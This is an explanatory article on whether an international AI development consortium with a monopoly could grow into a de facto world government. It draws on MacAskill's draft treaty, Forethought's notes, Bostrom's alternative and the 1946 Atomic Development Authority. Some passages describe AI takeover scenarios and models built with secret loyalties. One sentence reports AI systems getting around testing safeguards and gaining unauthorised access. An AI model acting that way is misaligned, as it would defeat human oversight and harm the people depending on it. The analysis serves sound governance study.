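# Mission creep from AI development consortium to global governing authority

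## What an AI consortium is and how organisations outgrow their mandates

An AI consortium is an organisation that several governments set up to develop advanced artificial intelligence together. Most proposals resemble the shared laboratories that governments already run in physics and astronomy. Some, including a full draft treaty, go further. They would give a single consortium the sole right to build the most capable AI systems and forbid companies and other states to compete with it. Its formal mandate would be limited to research and development. The question is whether it could end up governing anyway, by making security, economic and political decisions for the whole world.

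No AI consortium holds a monopoly as of December 2026, so evidence on whether one would outgrow its mandate has to come from ordinary international organisations. Some of these now do things their founders never wrote down, while others have kept to the same task for decades. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends on what exactly the consortium would monopolise.

### A monopoly is not a large laboratory

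Every international organisation has a charter, a treaty or other founding document in which its members set out what it may do and who decides. The tasks the charter assigns are the organisation's mandate. An AI consortium's mandate might be to develop frontier AI safely and share the benefits. This mandate is broader than it sounds, because what counts as frontier AI keeps changing.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, so a sole right to it is a continuing right to have more capable AI than everyone else. Those systems may eventually include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and do it more cheaply. They may later include superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. A government that signs the charter while frontier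 AI is a useful tool is therefore also granting a sole right to AGI and superintelligence, if they are developed.

The monopoly would also hold the model weights and the model specification. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and whoever has them can run it. The specification, sometimes called a constitution, sets out how the system should behave and whose instructions it follows. Today there are many developers, so a user who dislikes one specification can try an AI with another. Under a monopoly, a rule in the specification about what the world's best AI will refuse to help with would work rather like a law, though no parliament would have voted on it.

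A shared laboratory, by contrast, adds a competitor to the market. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes one such laboratory, with pooled resources and a free hand in research, modelled on the European particle physics centre near Geneva. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case at more length. Its 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write on behalf of what they call bridge powers, meaning states with real AI talent and computing power but far less than the United States or China.

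They think that if these states buy American or Chinese systems, the states will become dependent on a supplier that can copy their data, degrade or cut off the service, hold back its best models, build its own values into the product and set worse terms of trade. In their view, states that refuse to buy will fall behind in productivity, science and defence. The proposed solution is for the states to pool their resources and build a frontier model of their own.

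The argument concerns two powerful countries, but it does not depend on the supplier being a country. Every item on the list would also apply to a monopoly consortium, with the difference that its customers would have no rival supplier to turn to and could not found a second club. Membership would soften this, because members have votes, unlike the foreign customers of an American cloud company. How much it would help depends on how much influence those votes carry.

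### How members keep hold of an organisation

States create an international organisation to do something that none of them can do alone, or would trust another to do alone. They negotiate and ratify a charter, take seats on a council or assembly that meets a few times a year, and hire a permanent staff, the secretariat, to do the work between meetings. Political scientists call this delegation. The members hand over a task, along with money and staff, but keep some means of correcting the people who carry it out.

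Members usually control an organisation like this through votes, budgets and the right to leave. In the council, they appoint the director, approve the programme of work and can amend the charter, though often only unanimously or by a two-thirds majority. They can also pay their dues late or not at all. When the United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 1984 over complaints about its politics and management, the agency lost about a quarter of its budget.

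All of these checks fail to some extent even in normal times. The secretariat knows more about the work than the delegates who review it. A unanimity rule makes it hard to add a task to the charter, but it makes it just as hard to take back a task that the staff have picked up informally, because a single member who likes the arrangement can block the correction.

Member states would probably have less control over a consortium with a monopoly on frontier AI than over existing international organisations, though this is an inference because no such consortium has existed. The United States could leave UNESCO because it needed nothing that UNESCO supplied. A state that left the AI consortium would lose access to the best AI while its neighbours kept theirs. Members would also have less control through the budget as soon as the consortium could fund itself by charging for its models. They could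 still vote, but their votes would be an effective check only to the extent that delegates understood what they were voting on.

### Four ways the role can grow

The simplest way an organisation outgrows its mandate is that its members ask it to do more. Its staff are already competent, and founding a new organisation would take years of negotiation. Suppose a consortium had already been at work in September 2026, when a group of national leaders called for an institution to set standards for frontier AI and help verify that developers meet them. The consortium would have employed most of the people able to do the job, so giving it the job would have been easy and sensible. It would then have been inspecting the most capable systems as well as building them. No one usurps power in this process, because the members consent to each step, and an objector has to explain why this particular small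 step is the one to refuse.

Crises can also expand an organisation's mandate, when somebody has to act within days and the organisation has the means. For an AI consortium, the crisis might be a theft of model weights or an AI system that its operators can no longer shut down. The leaders who signed the September call stated that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, so such a crisis is plausible. Engineers who knew how to stop it would probably not wait for a treaty amendment, and most governments would not want them to.

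An organisation can also gain power less visibly, through others' dependence on it. If it allocates something others need, such as money or computing power, it can make help or access depend on the recipient's policies. This practice, called conditionality, lets an organisation with no authority to give orders get much of what it wants. Advice can have a similar effect. A finance ministry that drafts its budgets with the consortium's model remains legally free to reject every suggestion. But if it has lost the staff who could check the suggestions, that freedom has little practical value, even though no one decided to give it up.

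The last way, in which the organisation's own capability could make it the obvious decider, has no good precedent. The usual argument starts from an intelligence explosion, very fast progress that follows when AI systems do the research that improves AI. A consortium that went through one while nobody else was allowed to compete might gain a decisive capability, a technological lead so large that no other actor or group of actors could resist its holder. It would then be a de facto world government, a body that in practice has the last word on matters affecting all states, whatever its legal title. This could happen even if its staff did not want it. States would bring it their disputes, or wait to learn its view before acting, because its view would settle the matter.

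Abecassis and colleagues expect that AI near or above human level would itself speed up AI development. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said at the end of November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Neither the forecast nor Burnham's remark shows that the lead would become decisive. No international organisation has ever been stronger than all its members, so this point rests mostly on argument and analogy.

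A charter can limit some of these causes of expansion better than others. Requiring unanimous consent for new tasks slows down members who keep asking the organisation to do more, and an expiry date on emergency powers helps after a crisis. Neither measure addresses dependence, which grows without a vote. If an organisation had decisive capability, a legal limit on it would hold only as long as its leaders chose to respect it.

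### Creep and leap

Mission creep is the growth of an organisation's tasks beyond its mandate in many small steps. The term describes the pace of the growth rather than its cause. The World Bank is a fair example. Its 1944 charter bars its officers from interfering in the political affairs of its members and allows them to weigh only economic considerations. The Bank's first loan, in 1947, helped France to rebuild after the war. Over the following decades the Bank moved from power stations and roads into schools, health and poverty. Around 1990 its chief lawyer, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that some questions of how a country was governed, such as reform of its civil service or its courts, also counted as economic. The ban on politics was still in the charter, but the Bank had come to read it more narrowly.

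An authority leap is a sudden expansion of an organisation's powers in a crisis, justified by necessity. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer it did not supervise, because it feared that AIG's collapse would damage the financial system. It relied on a Depression-era clause that allowed such loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to rescue single firms and required it to lend through broad programmes, with the Treasury's approval.

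Once a crisis is over, the new powers may be withdrawn or contained (a rollback) or become permanent (a ratchet). Which happens depends largely on whether a body that can overrule the organisation survives the emergency. In 2010, the Federal Reserve still had a legislature above it that could do so.

Mission creep is hard to see while it happens, whereas a leap in authority has a clear date and people argue about it at the time. But if an intelligence explosion packed years of progress into a few months, a consortium could take many small, individually reasonable steps between one council meeting and the next, and the result would look like a leap to the returning delegates.

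### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has launched or called for a monopoly developer this autumn. The nearest thing to a consortium is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December with the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing and engineering than universities can provide. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private founders, including Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

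The frontier AI research lab planned by EU countries and the private sector will take the legal form of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which the OECD describes as a mechanism for EU member states to pool funding and other resources in joint digital projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 and that one aim is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

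EFAI is too small to dominate AI development for now. Its hundred million GPU hours a year are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. Abecassis and colleagues put American AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so even if each European chip were twice as fast as an H100, EFAI would have only about 2% of the American capacity. They also projected that the leading training run of 2027 would cost $2.8 billion, more than twice the initial sum EFAI's founders have announced. The founders have also based EFAI on open science, which would make any lead harder to keep.

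The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks for oversight, not a laboratory. When it was published on 21 September, its signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the Commission president. The list was still open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore founding an international body that could write standards, enable checks on whether developers follow them, and convene governments when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. This body would govern openly and by mandate from its first day. Without its own models, it could hardly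 become the default decision-maker by surpassing its members technically, but members could still give it more tasks and a crisis could still expand its role.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain, France and Japan did sign a milder text on 9 November, published in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to better incident reporting. They set up no new body, agreeing only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, which is hard to reconcile with giving one organisation a monopoly.

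Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, for 2027. According to Stanciuc, Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI, and in late November he again called for global action. An agreement could take many forms, and neither statement commits Britain to a joint AI developer.

The United States, by contrast, would press G20 members not to establish new bodies for governing AI, in meetings before the leaders' summit in Miami in December, according to a 1 September report, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for giving more weight to public trust and safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, as Stan points out, but national governments cite its language when they act at home.

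American opposition matters even more for a monopoly than for a standards body. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. A consortium without either country could bind only its own members, who would together hold at most about a tenth of that capacity.

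## A draft treaty for an AI consortium and the argument that it would become a world government

No government has proposed a monopoly consortium, so the only charters are ones that researchers have written. The most detailed is a draft treaty that the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026 under the working name "Intelsat for AGI". It covers who holds how many votes, who may train a large model, and what happens to a country that will not cooperate. MAGIC, a 2023 proposal, had a similar aim but no voting rules.

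### MAGIC, the forerunner

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a heavily guarded facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would make cloud computing companies block every other training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that go into training a model. Leading models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), so under this proposal only MAGIC could lawfully have trained another model that large. Member states would also refuse to sell AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

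Formally, MAGIC would do research and its members would do the policing, but the two roles are not clearly separate. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy recommendations centred on MAGIC, would also have the consortium set up emergency systems that let world leaders quickly halt AI development or deployment. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves call MAGIC a "global governance regime". They set aside whether states would agree to the plan and which laws would enforce it. They also don't describe a council or a voting rule, so their paper leaves open who would control the world's only advanced AI laboratory.

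### Members, outsiders and countries in good standing

MacAskill's draft treaty is an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. He describes it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. His model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the model fits because AGI, like satellites, will probably serve commerce more than war or science.

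The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply things chipmakers cannot do without. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Any other country could join by buying equity, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion, though companies would get no votes. The founders have a little under a tenth of the world's people. MacAskill concedes that this arrangement is unjust to everyone else but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

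A country that does not join can still be in "good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the organisation's permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or taken "other aggressive action" against members. In return it gets a fraction of the profits, paid access to any models the organisation opens up, the right to trade in products that AI has developed, and a promise that nobody will use the organisation's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that loses good standing loses these benefits and can no longer take part in AI-related trade.

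### What the organisation could do on its first day

The treaty's purpose clause is about building AGI, but five of its ten main powers concern other people's AI, other countries' trade or other governments' conduct.

| Power in the draft | Kind | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the company that will build AGI | Research | Two-thirds |
| Constrain the model specification | Regulation | Two-thirds |
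| Decide when to deploy a model | Regulation | Two-thirds |
| Approve or refuse others' training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and inspect them | Regulation | Apparently a simple majority |
| Raise or lower the 10^27 line | Regulation | Apparently a simple majority |
| Turn away a willing new member, and with it the right to buy frontier chips | Economic allocation | Two-thirds |
| Hand intellectual property to private companies | Economic allocation | Two-thirds |
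| Rule on a country's good standing, and so on its AI-related trade | Economic allocation and security | Two-thirds |
| Release model weights | Security | Two-thirds |
| Enforce the organisation's agreements | Security | Two-thirds |

Only the choice of contractor is clearly part of running a research project. An organisation with this charter would license other developers, ration chips and judge the conduct of states before it had trained a model. MacAskill's summary of the proposal openly gives the organisation a second aim besides developing AI, "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology", and does not restrict that aim to the organisation's own products. This leaves less room for mission creep than a charter like the World Bank's, because the mandate already covers much of what an organisation might otherwise take on through mission creep.

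Some of the powers would also grow without any amendment to the treaty. AI-related trade today means chips, cloud services and software, but once AGI exists, almost any traded product could count. A sanction that at first blocked only some imports would then be close to a full embargo.

The permit threshold would likewise cover more training runs over time. In September 2025, no known run reached the threshold of 10^27 FLOP. The largest, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half that, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That will not last long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, dates the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and extrapolates to about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number above 10^27 FLOP would be much lower but would also grow quickly.

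Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a compute cap does not pause AI progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models beneath it. Three years earlier, Hausenloy and colleagues had concluded that the regulator has to lower its threshold over time. MacAskill's draft lets the organisation set the threshold. To keep its monopoly, the organisation would therefore have to require permits from smaller and smaller developers, and it would already have the authority to do so.

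As a condition of their permits, developers above the line must accept inspections by the organisation to verify that they are not giving their model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This is narrower than the ban in MacAskill's own summary, in which members agree to end all frontier training outside the project. It is also awkward, because the organisation would be checking its would-be competitors for the same ability that it hoped to build itself.

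### Counting the votes

Votes would be allocated by equity, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight founders 15% together. The draft reserves 10% for countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States "call the shots day to day". Since the list of major decisions mentions neither permits nor the permit line, the United States would seemingly control both.

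Major decisions, including changes to the constraints on the specification, rulings on good standing, and amendments to the treaty itself, need two-thirds of the vote share. The United States needs another 14.67 percentage points to reach that threshold. The eight other founders together hold 15, which brings the founding group to 67%. Countries in good standing and later buyers hold the other 33% if every share carries a vote, but blocking a decision takes more than 33.3%. The nine founders, voting together, could therefore pass an amendment even if every other country opposed it.

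That calculation assumes that shares without votes count toward the total. The draft does not specify whether they do, and the answer greatly affects the result.

| Which shares carry votes | Total votes | US alone | US and the other eight founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All but the countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All but the later buyers' 23% | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
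| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer and their shares were left out of the count, the United States would have the two-thirds it needs to amend the treaty alone. It might even have two-thirds from the start, when the rules are easiest to rewrite, because MacAskill wants to sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, and nobody can vote those shares until they are sold. The United States would then lose its two-thirds only as other countries bought in. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership.

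MacAskill's summary includes a safeguard against this. A major decision would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine), so four founders could block an amendment however small their stakes. The treaty text omits this rule, along with the summary's board of governors, on which only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit.

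These are probably drafting mistakes in a plain-English text, not deliberate choices. Restoring the founders' consent or counting non-voting shares in the total would easily fix them. But they show that much of a consortium's constitution can depend on one sentence about share classes, which a negotiator in a hurry could easily miss.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

The treaty gives the organisation a good deal of formal authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), published the same day, makes the stronger claim that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, whatever its charter.

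If alignment works, developers can make an AI follow its specification. The obvious candidate to write that specification is the project's governing board, which would also rule on unclear cases and approve changes. The board would then control how its AI and later systems behave. If AGI set off a large intelligence explosion and quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other states without bloodshed, or sabotage every rival project. Unless somebody stopped it in time, the project would at some point determine what happens next for the world. It might choose to give the power back, for example by publishing its model weights, but the decision would be its own.

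Forethought presents this as one of several possibilities. Another is that progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. Forethought says it holds its lessons for governance weakly. The argument seems sound if you grant its steps, so the likelihood of its conclusion depends on how likely each step is.

### Would the board control the AI?

In MacAskill's treaty, the members hold formal power and vote on the constraints that the specification must meet. He wants those constraints to keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But a contractor would train the models, and the members would have to rely on the contractor or their own experts to tell them whether the finished model followed the rules. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a single project could probably install secret loyalties more easily, because fewer independent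 people would have the skill to expose them. If secret loyalties were installed, the member states would lose control to whoever ran the training, and the rest of the world would still face one dominant project, now run by people no government had chosen.

The assumption about alignment can also fail. One reader replied to the LessWrong version of the essay, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, that AGI leads to AI takeover whether or not developers align it. In that reader's view, humans would stay in charge only if the AGI deleted itself after giving governments the means to prevent another. The reader offers more assertion than argument, but it is a fair reminder that the board's control of the AI depends on the engineering working as well as on the law.

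### Would the lead become decisive?

A head start in AI matters more when progress is faster. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, and at today's pace nobody would call that lead decisive. MacAskill describes a much faster scenario in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If that progress were steady, a project that entered the intelligence explosion seven months before its nearest rival would have algorithms about 800 times as efficient as the rival's by the time the rival entered it. The figure is only illustrative, but a lead that large could be overwhelming.

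Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated intelligence explosion. That possibility justifies planning for one, but does not show that a consortium *would* become a government. According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill has become more hesitant about such a project because he now thinks it more likely that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

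There may also be no single project that reaches AGI first. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) raises the possibility that AGI emerges from a network of specialised AI agents with tools, none of them general on its own. MacAskill's permits apply to single training runs, so a network of models each trained with less than 10^27 FLOP would need no permit. The consortium would then hold a legal monopoly on AGI that already existed outside it. It could restore the monopoly only by regulating how other people's agents work together, which is a far larger job than licensing big training runs.

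### Could anyone stop it in time?

Whether an AGI project would end up governing the world depends on who builds the AGI. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts out far stronger, can monitor it and can take it over. A project run by one government has no government above it, but other states could threaten war, or withhold the equipment that chipmaking requires, until they got access to the weights. A consortium's broad membership makes it more legitimate, but also harder to resist with such threats, because its members would have more military power between them, might control the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer states outside to object.

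The legal monopoly then removes most of the remaining opposition. Rival developers are best placed to notice that a leading project is misbehaving, and they have a commercial reason to publicise it. Under the treaty, members promise not to run competing projects, and outsiders who try lose their good standing and their access to AI-related trade. Forethought made this point in 2024 about a single Western project, and added that competitors also push one another to sell capable AI widely and cheaply. A monopolist can promise to do the same, but its leaders can reverse that policy. The note asks what would stop such a project "from ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

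It does suggest ways to keep a leading project from gaining a decisive capability at all: outside oversight of how it trains and uses AI, cheap access to models close to its best, and a duty to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. MacAskill's treaty includes little of this. It offers countries in good standing access to models, but only those the organisation decides to open, and it does not require the sale of weights. Its other safeguards protect the founders from one another. Half of the computing power would sit outside the United States, and the summary adds kill switches and weights split among the founders, though the treaty text does not. These safeguards might stop Washington from seizing the project, but they would not protect a country that all nine founders had agreed to coerce.

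China is the obvious exception to this. If it stayed out, it would remain a competitor with a large share of the world's computing power. That would place some check on the consortium, but it would also mean the treaty had failed to create a monopoly.

Forethought answers that a government by several democracies would at least be unlikely to turn into a tyranny. The LessWrong version of the essay, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, includes a simple model. It assumes a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to agree, the chance is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16% for four countries.

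The model is useful mostly for showing how much the voting rules reduce the risk. If the United States can amend the treaty alone, *n* is one and the risk is still 20%. If it needs one large investor to agree, the risk is 4%. If six founders have to consent, it falls to about 1 in 16,000. These figures assume that leaders go bad independently of one another, which is doubtful for close allies who face the same emergency and perhaps take advice from the same AI. The real risk with several countries is therefore presumably higher than the formula gives.

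### The case for having one project

MacAskill's main reason for building such a consortium is that it could slow down when needed. Finke describes today's developers as competitors who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. A monopolist could stop, and MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also guard its model weights more easily and refuse to develop particularly dangerous uses.

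His other reason is that no single country should end up in control of superintelligence. He judges a consortium mostly against the alternatives. He thinks it would constrain any one government more than an American state project would, and that it is more feasible than a United Nations project, where the Security Council could deadlock. A published summary of a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the plan as mainly a safer alternative to a US-only project and not necessarily the ideal path. He is less sure that a consortium would be better than well-regulated private companies, and worries that it could bring bureaucracy, worse decisions and the concentration of power.

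This explains how Forethought could publish two notes that seem to contradict each other. In 2024 it compared one Western project with several and guessed, with much uncertainty, that centralising was probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It expected regulation to curb much of the racing between Western companies, and China to respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal weights. The 2026 proposal instead compares a consortium with a project that the United States runs alone. A consortium looks like a restraint if you think Washington is going to nationalise AGI, but like something to avoid if you think several regulated companies can continue.

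Whether or not a consortium would become a world government, the prospect is a reason for governments not to sign, and they may not want one. Finke considers a global AI project as one possible condition for relaxing an international limit on AI. He rates it high on verifiability but low on precedent and on preserving sovereignty. A successful project could become powerful compared with any one signatory, and founding such a body would be an unusual goal for a state.

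### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025), a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, proposes that one or more companies build AGI under the host government's rules. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would commit not to expropriate investors. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" with improvements, and does not claim high conviction.

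Bostrom's central argument is that property law already exists and has survived many tests, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be new, untried and slow to set up. He also disputes that public ownership is fairer. If the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8% of humanity would have no stake in it. He puts the inequality of that arrangement at 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 1 means that one person owns everything, against roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This is a much stronger objection to an American project than to MacAskill's consortium, which sets aside some equity for every country in good standing. Bostrom's model also provides two ways to stop a dangerous system, since the company can decline to build it and the government can forbid it.

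Bostrom argues that an international project would have a monopoly only if all the capable states made a binding agreement to give up their own efforts, and he doubts that the political will for this exists. If it did, he suggests, the same states might agree to give up their efforts in favor of a company in which they owned shares, though he accepts that they might do so only for an intergovernmental body.

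Forethought objects that companies are not built to govern. A private developer left to itself would align its AI to the chief executive or to the company's governance, and a chief executive with superintelligence could outmanoeuvre or ignore the board. Forethought also expects the government to step in at that point, hastily and without partners. Bostrom hopes to prevent this by giving powerful people at home and abroad shares to defend, and by keeping some of the data centres in other countries.

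Critics doubt that a government would honour such a promise once the stakes were high. Bostrom replies in *Open global investment comparisons and critique* that this doubt concerns whether the model will come about, not whether it is desirable, and that investors still trust American financial commitments. His first point concedes too much, because the model's main appeal is that it is realistic. The same page records an objection from Wei Dai, a commentator on AI risk, that the scheme rewards founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that governments could raise taxes on these founders and investors, short of confiscation.

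Events have moved some way in Bostrom's direction. Anthropic was a private company when he wrote, but in November 2026 it raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Buying shares doesn't necessarily give investors much say, however. In Bostrom's own illustration, founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each and the shares open to everyone carry one.

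Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several, but the question of world government depends on that choice. If there were several, competitors could expose a leader and catch up with it. If there were only one, he notes, the host government could refuse licences to everybody else and press other countries to ban their own projects. The chosen company would then lack rivals for the same reason that MacAskill's consortium would, and only one country's government could overrule it.

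## The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international body that would own the world's uranium. Of all government proposals, this Atomic Development Authority comes closest to the monopoly in MacAskill's draft. The first design made it an owner and operator with almost no power to punish anyone. Three months later, the official American version added punishments that no state could veto. Nobody ever built the Authority, so the episode is evidence of how people reason when they design a monopoly, but not of how a monopoly behaves.

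### Why inspectors would not be enough

In early 1946 the United Nations was setting up a commission on atomic energy, and the US government needed a plan to present to it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the problem to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Three others were company executives, and the fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer did the most to shape the result, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

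Most people who had thought about the problem wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and use inspectors to check compliance. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946) describes how its consultants started from this idea and unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for power and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector at a reactor cannot tell what the owner intends to do with the plutonium. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They also doubted that able people would take such a dreary job, and thought that full-time inspectors would soon fall behind the science and not know how to look for plants that worked on new principles.

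The consultants proposed that the Authority own the mines instead. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends, so inspectors no longer have to judge motives. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". Staff who designed and ran reactors themselves would also know what an illicit one looked like.

The Authority was meant to do research partly to support its policing. This matters for any proposal to confine an AI consortium to research and development, because the most careful designers of the earlier monopoly thought research and policing were inseparable.

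### What it would own, license and leave alone

The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon.

| Who would do it | Activities |
|---|---|
| The Authority alone | Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium; enriching uranium; running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it; research on atomic explosives |
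| States and companies, with the Authority's licence | Small research reactors; reactors that make radioactive materials; power reactors that run on "denatured" fuel, which is fuel mixed with material that makes it hard to use in a bomb |
| States and companies, with little or no control | Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry; purifying isotopes; most other research |

The consultants wanted the first row to be as short as possible and warned against centralising anything that security did not require. Even so, the Authority would have owned about half of the world's atomic power, because licensed power reactors would need fuel that only it could make, and making that fuel would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the licensed reactors produced. It would also have had to sell electricity inside national economies, choose which countries' mines to open and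 compensate the owners of any it took over. The consultants admitted that these were hard political questions and left the answers to whoever wrote the charter.

The licences would also have given the Authority influence inside laboratories. Because it would lease the fuel and keep the title to it, its staff would have the right to enter any laboratory using the fuel. They would visit as researchers and engineers offering advice, and inspect while they were there. The consultants thought it might be an advantage that these visits would hardly look like inspections, though a government receiving them might have disagreed.

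The line between dangerous and safe activities was also going to change, and the consultants expected the Authority to keep re-examining it. They did not settle whether changing it would take the consent of states, a UN vote or just an administrative decision by the Authority. The technology changed sooner than they expected. They wrote that people might never learn to reproduce the fusion that powers the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlling uranium still made sense, since a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off. But weapon designers later established that plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be used in a bomb, which undermined the consultants' confidence in denatured plutonium. A real Authority would presumably have had good reason to take back part of the power industry it had licensed, and doing so would have enlarged its monopoly.

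### Plants in many countries

The Authority would have had no army. At most the UN might post a guard at a plant, which the consultants expected to be little more than a token against the host country. They relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would also warn the other countries. Small stocks and denatured fuel would slow any attempt to make weapons, and the consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel of one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a few.

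Other countries would have decided how to respond to the warning, "either alone or in concert". The Authority would have owned an enormous amount of property with no means of defending it.

### Baruch adds punishment

The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American plan, thought the consultants' design was too weak. Baratta (2024), a historian who has long worked in the movement for world federation, writes in *Oppenheimer on Ending the Nuclear Arms Race* that Baruch objected that it provided only an early-warning system. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept most of the design and told the delegates that punishment was central.

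Baruch listed five offences. Two were illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb, and illegally possessing or separating the material for one. The other three, all against the Authority, were seizing its property or its licensees' plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence from it or in breach of one. These would be international crimes, and he suggested that individuals could be tried for them, as was then happening at Nuremberg.

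Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, though only for atomic energy. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers can block sanctions, including sanctions against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

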